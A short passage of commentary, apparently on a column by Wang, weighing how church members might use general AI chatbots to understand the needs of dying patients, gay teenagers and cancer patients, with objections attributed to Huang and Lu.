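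A model restricted to one church's material would be a poor guide for someone visiting a dying patient. Two thousand sermons may contain a lot about heaven but little about what worries her. A general model can suggest that she might want to talk about pain relief or an old quarrel with her sister, or just chat, and that long prayers may tire her. These are guesses about patients in general, so the visitor still has to ask her.

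Huang's point about secular standpoints becomes more pressing when the subject is sexual minorities. A conservative pastor may fear that members who ask a chatbot about the needs of gay people will also absorb its ethics. But Wang only suggests asking about needs, and a believer doesn't have to settle what the church should teach about sex before learning that a gay teenager is afraid of being thrown out of the house. It is harder to separate the teenager's needs from church teaching when he needs the church to accept him, a case Wang doesn't discuss in the column.

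Lu sees another way the plan could fail. He says that many people ask AI questions and then do nothing, because they think understanding is enough. For example, someone could learn about the needs of cancer patients but never visit one.
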